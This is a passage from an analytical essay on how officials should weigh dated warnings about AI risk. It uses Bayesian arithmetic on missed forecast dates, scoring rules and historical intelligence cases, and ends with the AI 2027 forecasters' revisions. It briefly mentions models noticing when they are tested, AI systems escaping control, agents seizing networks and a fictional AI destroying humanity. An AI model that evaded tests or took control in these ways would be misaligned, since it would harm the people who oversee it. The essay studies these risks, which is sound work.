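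Clarke's treatment of critics can protect a warner from fair objections. His example is James Hansen, a climate scientist who expects seas to rise faster and further than the UN's panel does. Other experts told Clarke that Hansen was making leaps of faith, though none said his data were wrong. Clarke calls this "scientific reticence", the refusal to conclude anything until it is too late. Clarke may be right about Hansen, but people can draw a bad conclusion from good data. For example, Iraq really had tried to buy aluminium tubes, but the analysts were wrong about what the tubes were for.

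The manner of the person giving a warning should count for almost nothing, either for or against it. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* quotes Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, as saying that many Cassandras have "a special talent for burning bridges". Many cranks do too, so officials who dismiss rude people should stop, but they shouldn't start treating rudeness as a sign of insight.

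Recognised expertise is a better guide, but requiring it would have excluded the lookouts in Israel and the two privates at the radar station on Oahu, who were worth hearing because of what they could see. An official should therefore ask what the person giving the warning was in a position to observe, separately for each field of the record. Coxon trained models, so he is a good source on whether models notice that someone is testing them, but that experience gives him no special knowledge of how governments will behave in 2029.

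One of Clarke's tests bears directly on whether a warning is true. He says that people with a sound case give their data to other experts and invite them to prove the case wrong. This only helps if somebody competent accepts. Harry Markopolos took mathematical evidence against Madoff to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times, and the lawyers there could not follow it. An AI company's employee may be unable to hand over the data. Officials should then raise the claim with the company and its outside evaluators before they count not sharing it against the employee.

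### Scoring people who report low odds

Clarke's preference for people who have never predicted a disaster is hard to reconcile with Grabo's point about Pearl Harbor, that a 10% danger can be worth a warning. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues against Clarke's preference on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet. She reasons that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent one loss. At such odds, most alarms will be false even when the warner is right to raise them.

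She also admits that someone who always says "it was only a small chance" could raise any number of alarms and never be proved wrong. She proposes collecting each person's predictions and scoring them as a set, instead of denouncing the person for any one that didn't come true.

Judging an analyst by their track record takes a large set of warnings. Suppose an analyst gives twenty unrelated warnings and puts each at 5%. If the estimates are sound, about one of the events should happen. The chance that none does is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a blank record after twenty warnings is quite ordinary. The chance of exactly one is 38%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

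A blank record is still some evidence of exaggeration. Officials might start out thinking that the analyst is equally likely to be sound or to exaggerate fivefold. If the analyst exaggerates, the true chance each time is 1%, and the record would be blank 82% of the time. The table shows how their suspicion should grow if nothing ever happens.

| Warnings, none fulfilled | Chance if 5% is right | Chance if 1% is right | Credence that the analyst exaggerates |
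|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 70% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% | 92% |

One unfulfilled warning shifts the officials' estimate by only one percentage point. After sixty, they should have largely stopped relying on the analyst's numbers, but a 1% chance of a catastrophe may still deserve a response.

These figures assume that the warnings are independent. Twenty warnings that successive AI models might escape, all based on one theory of how AI behaves, are closer to a single warning given twenty times. If either all of them came true or none did, there would be a 95% chance that none did, and a record of no correct warnings would mean very little.

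The scoring rule also needs care. The usual one, the Brier score, averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower scores are better. If one of the twenty events happens, the analyst scores 0.0475. A colleague who said every time that there was no danger scores 0.05, which is only slightly worse, and in the 36% of cases where nothing happens, the colleague scores better. A logarithmic score separates them much more sharply because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put the chance of a real event at zero. An office that scores warnings should use a logarithmic score or a similar rule, and should also make people who reassure it state a probability.

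Few people who warn about AI have stated enough separate probabilities for this to work, but some now give at least one. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, estimated a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Patel (2026) reported the estimate in *Paul Christiano* on 16 November. If the year passes quietly, officials should lower their trust in Christiano only slightly, because he considered that outcome twice as likely as the alternative.

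### What a forecasting record can show

Disasters are rare, so it would be convenient to judge people on forecasts that can be checked sooner. The largest test of whether this works is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022. They forecast AI progress, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

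Four of the 38 were about AI benchmarks. The percentages are the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
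| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were badly surprised, the superforecasters more than the experts. The likelihood ratio on the Olympiad result favours the experts by nearly four to one. However, the same rapid improvement in language models led to all four results, so they are not separate surprises.

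The experts were not more accurate on every subject. Both groups expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is an easy gain for any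 institution that can ask more than one person.

Short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to long-run beliefs, which is the most important finding for triage. People who forecast the 38 questions well were about as worried about existential risk as people who forecast them badly, and all the correlations were close to zero. With only 38 questions, the study could have missed a modest relationship, and the next large batch of answers is not due until 2030.

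An official can use someone's good record on AI progress when judging their claims about capabilities and dates, but has little reason to extend that trust to their estimate of extinction risk. A superforecaster who expected too little of AI in 2022 may still be right that disaster is unlikely, even if an expert who foresaw the progress disagrees.

### Who gains from alarm and who from reassurance

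When someone who gives a warning has no track record, people often judge them by their motives instead. Almost everyone who speaks about AI risk has a motive, and usually has reasons both to overstate the risk and to understate it.

| Speaker | Reasons to sound the alarm | Reasons to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Their product looks powerful; new rules may burden rivals more | Salary, shares and loyalty to colleagues; fear of regulation |
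| Campaigners | Attention and donations | Fear of crying wolf; a wish to look moderate |
| Academics | Funding and notice for a new danger | A reputation for caution; grants from industry |
| Sceptics | Publicity for a dramatic change of mind | An audience that enjoys debunking; years of saying so in public |
| Vendors | Fear sells security products | Calm sells AI products and chips |

Clarke and Eddy themselves belong in the last row. When they wrote about Yudkowsky, Clarke headed a security-risk firm and advised a company that sold AI for cybersecurity, and Eddy ran an intelligence firm. They were also urging the White House to set up a National Warning Office. A reader who applied their book's test for paid critics would want to apply it to paid warners too, though none of this makes the book wrong.

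An official can use probability to discount a warning for motive without claiming to know what the speaker is thinking. The official estimates how likely this person would be to give the warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not, then divides the first by the second to get a likelihood ratio. A vendor might issue a warning 95% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, for a ratio of about 1.2. An engineer whose warning will cost a bonus might speak up 50% of the time if the danger is real and 5% if it isn't, for a ratio of 10. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but to make them an official has to consider what the speaker stood to lose. Christiano, for example, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, which would hurt the company on whose board he sits. A cynic could answer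 that his estimate also makes OpenAI's technology sound formidable.

Motive matters much less when anyone can check the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized Yudkowsky and Soares for resting their case on vague theory, parables and analogies. The three had founded a company to automate work, and they began by admitting that critics thought what they were doing would destroy the world. They had a strong reason to want Yudkowsky to be wrong. But their complaint was about a published book, so readers can settle it by reading the book.

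In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport thinks people who had spent years obsessing over rogue AI seized on recent progress as proof that they were humanity's potential saviours. That may be true of some, but someone could question the motives of a writer who has spent years explaining that AI will stall in much the same way, and neither criticism helps an official predict what AI will do. He does have a point about community. If a dozen people have read the same essays and argued with one another for a decade, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a dozen independent judgments.

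### Patel, Erdil and the testing of reassurance

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, was for some time mildly reassuring about AI. On the Limitless Podcast, he once put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls that for a year and a half he was one of the main people arguing that AI models were held back by their poor ability to learn on the job. Early in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

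Patel (2026) publicly changed his mind on 13 November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

It is reasonable to give a convert a little extra weight, since admitting a mistake is unpleasant and Patel had built part of his reputation on the earlier view. The extra weight should be small because a startling reversal also attracts an audience. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay, so officials who already have that forecast on file should not count Patel's as wholly independent confirmation.

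Patel's reasons are a better basis for judgment than his change of mind. Some of them are other people's measurements. METR found that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Officials can get these figures from METR and Anthropic, so Patel's repeating them adds no evidence.

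Patel bases his argument on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. AI is especially good at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. Patel argues that AI research is largely made up of such problems, because a company can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that most of the work is choosing measures that a model cannot game. Patel answered that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text outside its training data. An institution deciding whether to adopt his view should ask AI researchers to assess that dispute and should disregard his change of heart.

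Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared in a podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, but by late November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040. "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean quite the same thing, but he seems to have moved his date about 15 years earlier in well under two years. Someone whose estimates keep moving in one direction has probably been adjusting too slowly, and the same would be true of an alarmist who postponed the date every year.

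Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. His employer builds frontier AI, which gives him an interest in longer estimates of when AI will become very powerful, though Google also profits when people believe its AI will soon reach that point. His argument doesn't depend on his employer. He doubts that AI can keep improving itself for long on a fixed supply of computing power and data, and considers the evidence that it can too weak to justify high confidence.

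Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Both agreed that the gap between their estimates was not very large, and that on either estimate the world needs a plan it does not have. A minister who treated Erdil's view as reassuring because of the 2040 date would be ignoring a one-in-five chance of the same event within about two years.

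## What a missed date says about the danger itself

Suppose 2029 begins without an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of one by then above 50%, will have to explain his forecast, and somebody will propose closing any office the minister set up to prepare. The minister should be less worried, but how much less depends mainly on how likely the explosion was to have happened by then if the danger was real.

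### The calculation

Let p be the institution's credence, before the date, that the mechanism is real. Let F be the chance that, if it is real, the event would have come by the date. Imagine 100 warnings, each with a p of 30%, so that about 30 of them concern real dangers. If F is 50%, 15 of those events arrive on time. That leaves 85 warnings whose dates have passed quietly, and 15 of the 85 still concern real dangers. The credence after a miss is therefore 15/85, or about 18%. The general formula is

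p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

and it assumes that the event cannot happen if the mechanism isn't real.

| F | Credence after a miss, from 10% | From 30% | From 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 26% | 55% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 13% |

The rule is even simpler in odds form, where the new odds are the old odds multiplied by 1 − F. If F is 50%, odds of 30 to 70 become 15 to 70.

F has to be the institution's own estimate, not the alarmist's. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. A campaigner says it is real and 90% likely to strike by December, but the ministry's advisers think that even a real danger of this kind would have only a 20% chance of striking by then. If December comes and nothing has happened, the ministry should lower its credence from 30% to 26%. If it uses the campaigner's figure instead, it will drop to 4% because one person was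 overconfident about the date. That overconfidence is a good reason to distrust the campaigner's next date, but it should further lower the ministry's credence in the danger only if the 30% was based partly on the campaigner's word.

F also depends on what people did after the warning, which is why the two Y2K estimates, with and without repairs, were so far apart.

When an AI warning combines a claim about capability with a claim about harm, officials can often tell which of the two failed. Suppose a ministry puts a 30% probability on the claim that some AI agents will take over large networks once they are able to. It thinks there is a 50% chance that agents will be able to by the warning's date, whether or not the claim is true. If they are able to by then and the claim is true, the ministry thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing damage by that date. F, the probability of seeing damage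 by the date if the claim is true, is therefore 50% × 80%, or 40%.

| What officials know after the date | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Only that no damage has occurred | 20% |
| The agents never became able to do it | 30% |
| The agents became able to do it and did no damage | 8% |

If a predicted capability has not arrived by the forecast date, nobody has tested the claim that it would cause harm, so confidence in that claim should not change. The complaint that AI systems "keep not ending the world" is therefore a valid argument only about systems that could have done so.

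### Why quiet years can raise the risk for next year

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyzes the search for a letter that is 80% likely to be in a desk, with an equal chance of being in each of eight drawers. Each time a drawer turns out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, and the chance that it is in the last drawer has risen from 10% to the same 33%.

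Few people see this unaided. Of 61 American students who answered questions about the desk or a similar late-night bus, only 12 correctly said which way both probabilities move, and none got the numbers right. Many held one of the probabilities fixed, as if it were a property of the desk. Other students did better when the researchers drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, to show where the missing 20% had gone, and a third of them got the numbers right.

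A dated danger can also be pictured as 100 equally likely tickets, one of which is true. Seventy are marked "never", and the other 30 are marked with a year, three for each of the next ten. Each year that passes without the event rules out three tickets. After five such years, 85 tickets remain and 15 of them carry a year, so the probability that the danger is real has fallen from 30% to 18%. But the probability that it arrives in the coming year has risen from 3% to 3.5% (3 in 85). An institution can therefore lower its estimate of the danger without having reason to relax its guard over the next twelve months.

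The rise depends on how the probability of the danger is spread over time. Falk and colleagues also consider a drunk who tries the keys on a ring without setting aside the ones that failed. His chance of success never improves from one try to the next, and each failure makes it more likely that he has the wrong ring. The same reasoning applies to a danger that, if real, has the same chance of occurring every year, so each year without it makes it less likely that the danger is real.

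| Quiet years | Ten equally likely years: danger is real | Strikes next year | Constant 10% a year if real: danger is real | Strikes next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 18% | 3.5% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 4% | 4.1% | 14% | 1.4% |

An asteroid strike is about equally likely every year, but if the danger from advanced AI is real, its yearly chance probably grows, because the systems get more capable each year.

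The table also helps in assessing a forecaster who keeps postponing the date. An honest forecast can slip even if nobody made a mistake. With ten equally likely years, the midpoint of the possible dates starts five years away. After five quiet years it is two and a half years away, so the forecast has slipped by two and a half years. With a constant 10% chance each year, the midpoint is always about six and a half years away, so the date slips by a full year every year. A forecaster who postpones by a year every year while insisting that AI is steadily approaching the threshold is therefore contradicting themselves. Either the threshold is further off than they thought, and they should explain how they learned that, or the danger isn't getting closer.

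### Somebody's date has nearly always passed

Newspapers often report the earliest date that any forecaster gives. If 20 unbiased forecasters estimate when something will happen, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the earliest date will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too early. With a standard deviation of four years, that is about seven and a half years, even though no one exaggerated. The gap grows with the number of forecasters, from about 1.2 standard deviations for five to 2.5 for a hundred. Real forecasters read one another's work, which narrows the gap. If half the variance of their errors is common to all 20, the earliest date is on average about 1.3 standard deviations too early.

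If each of the 20 independent forecasters is as likely to be early as late, the chance that at least one date passes before the event is over 99.999%. "People have predicted this before and been wrong" is therefore true of almost any real danger that enough people have tried to date. The latest of the 20 dates is just as likely to fall after the event, so relying on it is no safer. An official who wants a figure for F should work from the middle of the group and treat the earliest date's failure as something that was nearly certain to happen.

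Lists of failed doomsday predictions have a selection problem. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, so people can only ever observe failures. Such a list is decent evidence about the sort of people who predict the end of the world, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the world is.

### Hans Oster and the postponed attack

An attacker's own plan is a poor guide to the date of the attack. Grabo's article on timing, *Strategic Warning*, cites a study by Barton Whaley of 162 cases in which commanders had fixed a day for an operation. About 44% went late, 5% went early and 51% kept to the schedule. A spy who read the order and reported it faithfully would have had the wrong date nearly half the time. About 56% of the operations had started by the end of the planned day, so F is about 56% for a source that good. Most people who warn about AI have no order to read, and their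 F for any particular month should be much lower.

Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, detested the Nazis and passed Hitler's plans to his friend Bert Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. In August 1939 Sas told The Hague that Germany would invade Poland on the 25th. Hitler gave the order that day but then withdrew it, and Sas lost credibility at home. Germany invaded a week later.

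Oster then supplied nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking the Netherlands, beginning with 12 November 1939. The Dutch took the first one seriously. *Alle verloven in Nederland ingetrokken* ("All leave in the Netherlands cancelled") describes their response on 9 November, when the army recalled some 40,000 soldiers from leave and the defence minister ordered the flooding of more than 5,000 hectares in front of a defensive line. About 2,000 people had to leave their homes, and the government bought their cattle. The attack did not come, and Hitler is said to have postponed it 29 times in all.

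On the evening of 9 May 1940 the War Office telephoned a Dutch official with a message from the intelligence service: "Tomorrow at dawn; hold tight." In *The Bolt from the Blue* the official admits that there had been false alarms before, but says that no earlier warning had been so definite. General Winkelman, the Dutch commander, alerted the troops on the German frontier that night, so Grabo's statement that the Dutch failed even to alert their forces is a little too harsh. But he left the alert level elsewhere to local commanders, and nobody warned the air force.

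Applying the formula mechanically would have served the Dutch even worse. Someone who began at 60%, set F at 50% for each date, and counted only the absence of an attack would have been at about 4% after five dates and practically zero after 29, on the eve of the invasion. That calculation leaves out relevant evidence: Oster reported the postponements as well as the dates, and a real plan repeatedly delayed by bad weather would produce exactly that record. A fabricator could have invented postponements too, so the better evidence was that the German army stayed in place, which the Dutch could check. The misses were also not independent, because one spell of bad weather could spoil several dates.

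Analysts make the same mistake without any formula. Grabo describes how, in October 1969, American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving unusually early towards the Plain of Jars in Laos and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because their readers had begun to question it, though they still believed it themselves. The offensive began in February 1970. In August 1968, analysts were most alert at the start of the month, when Soviet forces were ready to invade Czechoslovakia. Moscow reached a shaky agreement with Prague instead. The assessments then began to play down an invasion even as more divisions moved into Poland, and Soviet tanks crossed the Czechoslovak border on the night of the 20th.

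Grabo uses cases like these to rank the judgments analysts make by how reliable they are. Analysts can often judge well whether an enemy is preparing to attack. They do less well on whether the preparations are complete, worse on when they will be complete, and worst on the day of the attack. An official with an AI warning can use much the same order. A judgment about whether AI is taking over a growing share of AI research deserves more trust than any claim about the month in which it will take over the rest.

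### Deciding which belief to give up

Oster's warning was sound even though his dates failed. The general problem is an old one in the philosophy of science. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) quotes him as saying that the physicist can test "only a whole group of hypotheses", and that a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong without showing which. The philosopher W. V. Quine later wrote that beliefs face the evidence "as a corporate body", a phrase that Gershman (2019) takes up.

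A dated warning combines a central claim about the mechanism that makes AI dangerous with auxiliary hypotheses, such as that companies can buy enough chips or that no government steps in. If the date passes without the predicted event, a believer can always reject an auxiliary hypothesis and keep the mechanism.

Sometimes it is right to keep a theory after a failed prediction and give up another assumption instead. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they again kept the laws and predicted a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein showed that Newton's theory was at fault.

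In 2001, the philosopher Michael Strevens used Bayes' theorem to work out how much a failed prediction should count against a central claim and how much against the auxiliary assumptions. His formula is at the head of this section, with F as the credence that the auxiliaries hold. The more confident you were in the auxiliaries, the more the failure should lower your confidence in the central claim. So someone who called the timing assumptions solid before the date cannot call them shaky afterwards and stay just as confident in the mechanism.

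Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, looked at the whole series of repairs. He called a research programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the repairs only explain away the last failure. Proposing Neptune was a progressive repair. If a forecaster blames a missed date on a shortage of chips, an official can apply Lakatos's test by asking what else the shortage should have caused. Companies should be waiting for deliveries, and AI progress should speed up when new chip factories open. If neither is true, the forecaster is only explaining away the missed date.

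The same reasoning shows that a miss should weigh heavily in two cases. The first is when a date moves by more than the passage of time justifies, with no other new evidence. (The *AI 2027* forecasters have revised their dates more than once, and whether they gave reasons matters more than how often they did it.) The second is when the steps that were supposed to come first haven't happened. Suppose officials give the mechanism a 30% chance of being real. They also think the probability that AI would by now be doing most of the research at leading companies is 80% if the mechanism is real and 30% if it isn't. If AI isn't doing most of that research, their credence in the mechanism should fall to about 11%. That is a bigger drop than the missed date alone would cause with F at 50%.

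### Paul Ehrlich and the famines that did not come

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*. He argued that population growth had outrun food production, or that the "stork had passed the plow" (quoted in The Conversation's *A long fuse*). Reason's obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), reprints his prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

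His death in March 2026 revived the argument about whether his alarm was false or only premature. The New York Times called his forecasts "premature" in its obituary. *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), an opinion piece from the Genetic Literacy Project, objects strongly to that word and says he was wrong from the start.

The opinion piece makes the better case. Ehrlich said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but the rate fell. Population growth, the supposed cause, had ample opportunity to produce the disaster, since the population more than doubled after he wrote. Yet famines killed about 1.1 million people in the entire 2010s. His defenders also can't say that better crops and food aid averted the disaster, as engineers could say of their work on Y2K, because he had written that it would come "in spite of any crash programs".

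All this makes F very high, because if food and population had stood as he described, famine on that scale during the 1970s would have been perhaps 90% likely. A reader who thought in 1968 that his account had a 50% chance of being right should have lowered that to about 9% by 1980. Cambridge Blog (2017) notes that later editions moved the famines to the 1980s. After a second miss with the same F, the reader should have been at 1%.

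When a forecast of famine misses its date, a weaker claim survives, that a finite planet cannot feed an endlessly growing population. This is surely true, and it has no date. People are entitled to fall back on it, but officials should then open a new record for it and assess its credence and urgency separately, without carrying over the urgency of the failed forecast.

Oster and Ehrlich both kept predicting dates that passed, but they differ in whether the supposed cause remained a threat. In the spring of 1940 the German army was still on the border and needed only an order to move. Ehrlich expected population growth to cause famine, but by 1990 the world had billions more people and was feeding them better.

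### The Soviet bomb of 1949

A reassuring forecast can also give a date, and the event may come sooner, as the first Soviet atomic bomb did. In October 1946 US intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the estimate became more precise but less accurate as the analysts refined it. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date. One of their reports, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gives mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible".

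The analysts repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested a bomb. According to the National Security Archive, they did so again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test. On these figures, the date they considered most probable was almost four years after the test, a somewhat smaller error than the five or more years that Langan Riekhof and Lin give.

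Good evidence had been available since early 1947. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nothing else required so much of it. Shipping papers showed that some was going to a known uranium plant near Moscow. The amount implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

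But the analysts believed, from pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore for a programme of that size, so they concluded that the programme must be going badly. They trusted this old assumption over a fresh report. The assumption was wrong, because the Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals. Steury adds that the analysts had based their timetable on America's own progress, although the Soviets had spies, captured German scientists, and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

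An official who hears that some AI capability is at least ten years off should treat the claim like any other dated forecast and ask how likely the capability is to come sooner and which single assumption the ten years rest on. In 1948 that assumption was about uranium ore, and somebody could have looked for evidence about it.

### Warnings that are bound to come early

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a story about a doctor to defend people who warn too soon. A patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 mg may not be safe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, and each time the patient takes the dose and is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that if something must happen eventually, saying "maybe it will happen now" is not a failed prediction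 when it doesn't happen.

The doctor's position is an example of the hope function. Suppose he thought each of the four doses had a 15% chance of being the first fatal one, and that there was a 40% chance none would be fatal. After three safe doses, the chance that the fourth would be fatal rises to 15 in 55, or 27%, even though the patient has become bolder.

Alexander's conclusion is still slightly too generous, because the safe doses should have cut the doctor's credence that any of the four was fatal from 60% to 27%. Alexander allows for this kind of update in his own arithmetic, where he compares two theories about Vladimir Putin. In the first, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine brings a 2% chance that Putin uses a nuclear weapon. In the second, it brings none. Someone who starts with even odds between the two should lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%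 after three deliveries without a nuclear strike.

He also gives a case that the defence doesn't cover. His invented Penny Panic announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. The chance of that doesn't climb towards certainty as elections pass, so her failed predictions count against her as usual. If she says 90% each time, and a listener starts with even odds that she knows something, three Republican terms that leave democracy intact should reduce those odds to about one in a thousand.

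Alexander groups AI with the drug example because it would be astonishing if AI never became dangerous. He is right about its capabilities, and AI agents have already broken into another company's systems. But AI that is capable of causing a catastrophe need not eventually cause one. A ministry still has to estimate the probability that it will, and should lower that estimate a little for every capable system that does no harm.

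### Planning the change of mind in advance

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the risk from AI very seriously, once overheard someone worried about it say that he would accept evidence for concern but "only a priori arguments for comfort". Carlsmith objects that today's credence has to equal the average of the credences you might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probability. With p at 30% and F at 50%, there is a 15% chance that the event happens and the credence rises to 100%, and an 85% chance that it doesn't and the credence falls to 18%. The weighted average is 30%, the same as today's credence. So anyone who would become more worried if the event happened has to become less worried if it doesn't.

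An institution may still be able to predict the direction in which its estimate of the danger will change. Carlsmith, borrowing from Katja Grace, imagines a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death starts at 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will pass no sign, and their risk will then be 10%. Likewise, a ministry that thinks powerful AI is probable and disaster less likely can expect to grow more worried as AI advances, without having been careless before.

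A credence should never have more than a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold, or more than an even chance of doubling. If a ministry gives a 1% chance to an AI catastrophe, but knows that a serious incident would raise its estimate to 10% and thinks such an incident is as likely as not within two years, its estimate should already be at least 5%. Carlsmith found that he had made a similar mistake. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 while giving a 65% chance to the kind of AI that could cause it, which implied a risk of only about 8% once such AI existed. When he imagined facing it, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he decided that 5% had been too low. He admits that this is a judgment call, since someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't judge the danger by the fear they will feel on the plane.

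### Can the alarm ever be wrong?

A sceptic may well feel cheated by now, because it seems that no missed date can prove the alarmist wrong. The alarmist can explain the first miss by calling the timing an auxiliary hypothesis, and after a second can cite the hope function to argue that the danger for the coming year may be higher than ever.

Each missed date should still lower credence in the danger. Let p be the credence that the danger is real, and F the chance that the event would happen by the forecast date if it is. With F at 50% each time, a p of 30% falls to 18%, 10%, 5% and then 3% after four missed dates. A forecaster can soften these drops by claiming a lower F, but that makes the warning less urgent. With p at 30% and F at 5%, the chance of the event by the date is 1.5%, which may justify precautions if the harm is terrible but is too low to call the event imminent. A forecaster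 who demands emergency measures because disaster is close has to claim a high F, and a year without the event then seriously weakens the case.

The weak point is F, a judgment that people can choose afterwards to suit themselves. Once a date has passed, believers will remember thinking it was unlikely, and sceptics will remember that everyone was certain of it. The institution should therefore write down p and F when it records the warning, along with the steps it expects to see first and the credence it will hold if the date passes without incident. It may still depart from that credence later, as the Dutch should have done while the German army was on their border, but it will have to name the evidence for doing so.

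Some dangers may give no sign until the end. Carlsmith allows that things could look fairly fine just before they go very wrong. In that case, calm years are only weak evidence against the danger, and the estimate of its probability stays close to the one the original argument supported. But a forecaster who can name no observation that would lower their estimate cannot justifiably cite the latest incident as a reason to raise it.

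## A worked case: the AI 2027 forecast, 2025 to 2026

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026, and they published enough of their reasoning for an outsider to follow. Institutions can practise triage on this record because they had to judge each revision without knowing the next.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In March 2027 OpenBrain starts to widely use superhuman coders, AI systems that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. They help build their successors, and by the end of that year OpenBrain has superintelligence. In one of the story's two endings the company slows down, and in the other it races on and the AI eventually wipes out humanity.

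The 2027 in the title was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. An event can be more likely in 2027 than in any other year and still probably happen after 2027, because the later years together have more of the probability. Many readers took the title as the authors' central estimate, and the authors added a note explaining the distinction in November 2025, seven months after publication.

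They had also asked outsiders for estimates. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the forecasting company's staff studied the AI 2027 models and concluded that superhuman coders would arrive later, in about 2032, because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention.

In April 2025 an official could not have tested the mechanism, but many of the story's milestones were due within months. The official could easily have copied them into the record, with the medians beside them, and assigned someone to check them at the end of the year.

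### The dates slip

Over 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman coder slipped to 2029. He cited better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. Eli Lifland, a co-author, moved his to about 2032, which was FutureSearch's forecast. In 2026 the two men mostly forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

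| Forecast as of | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
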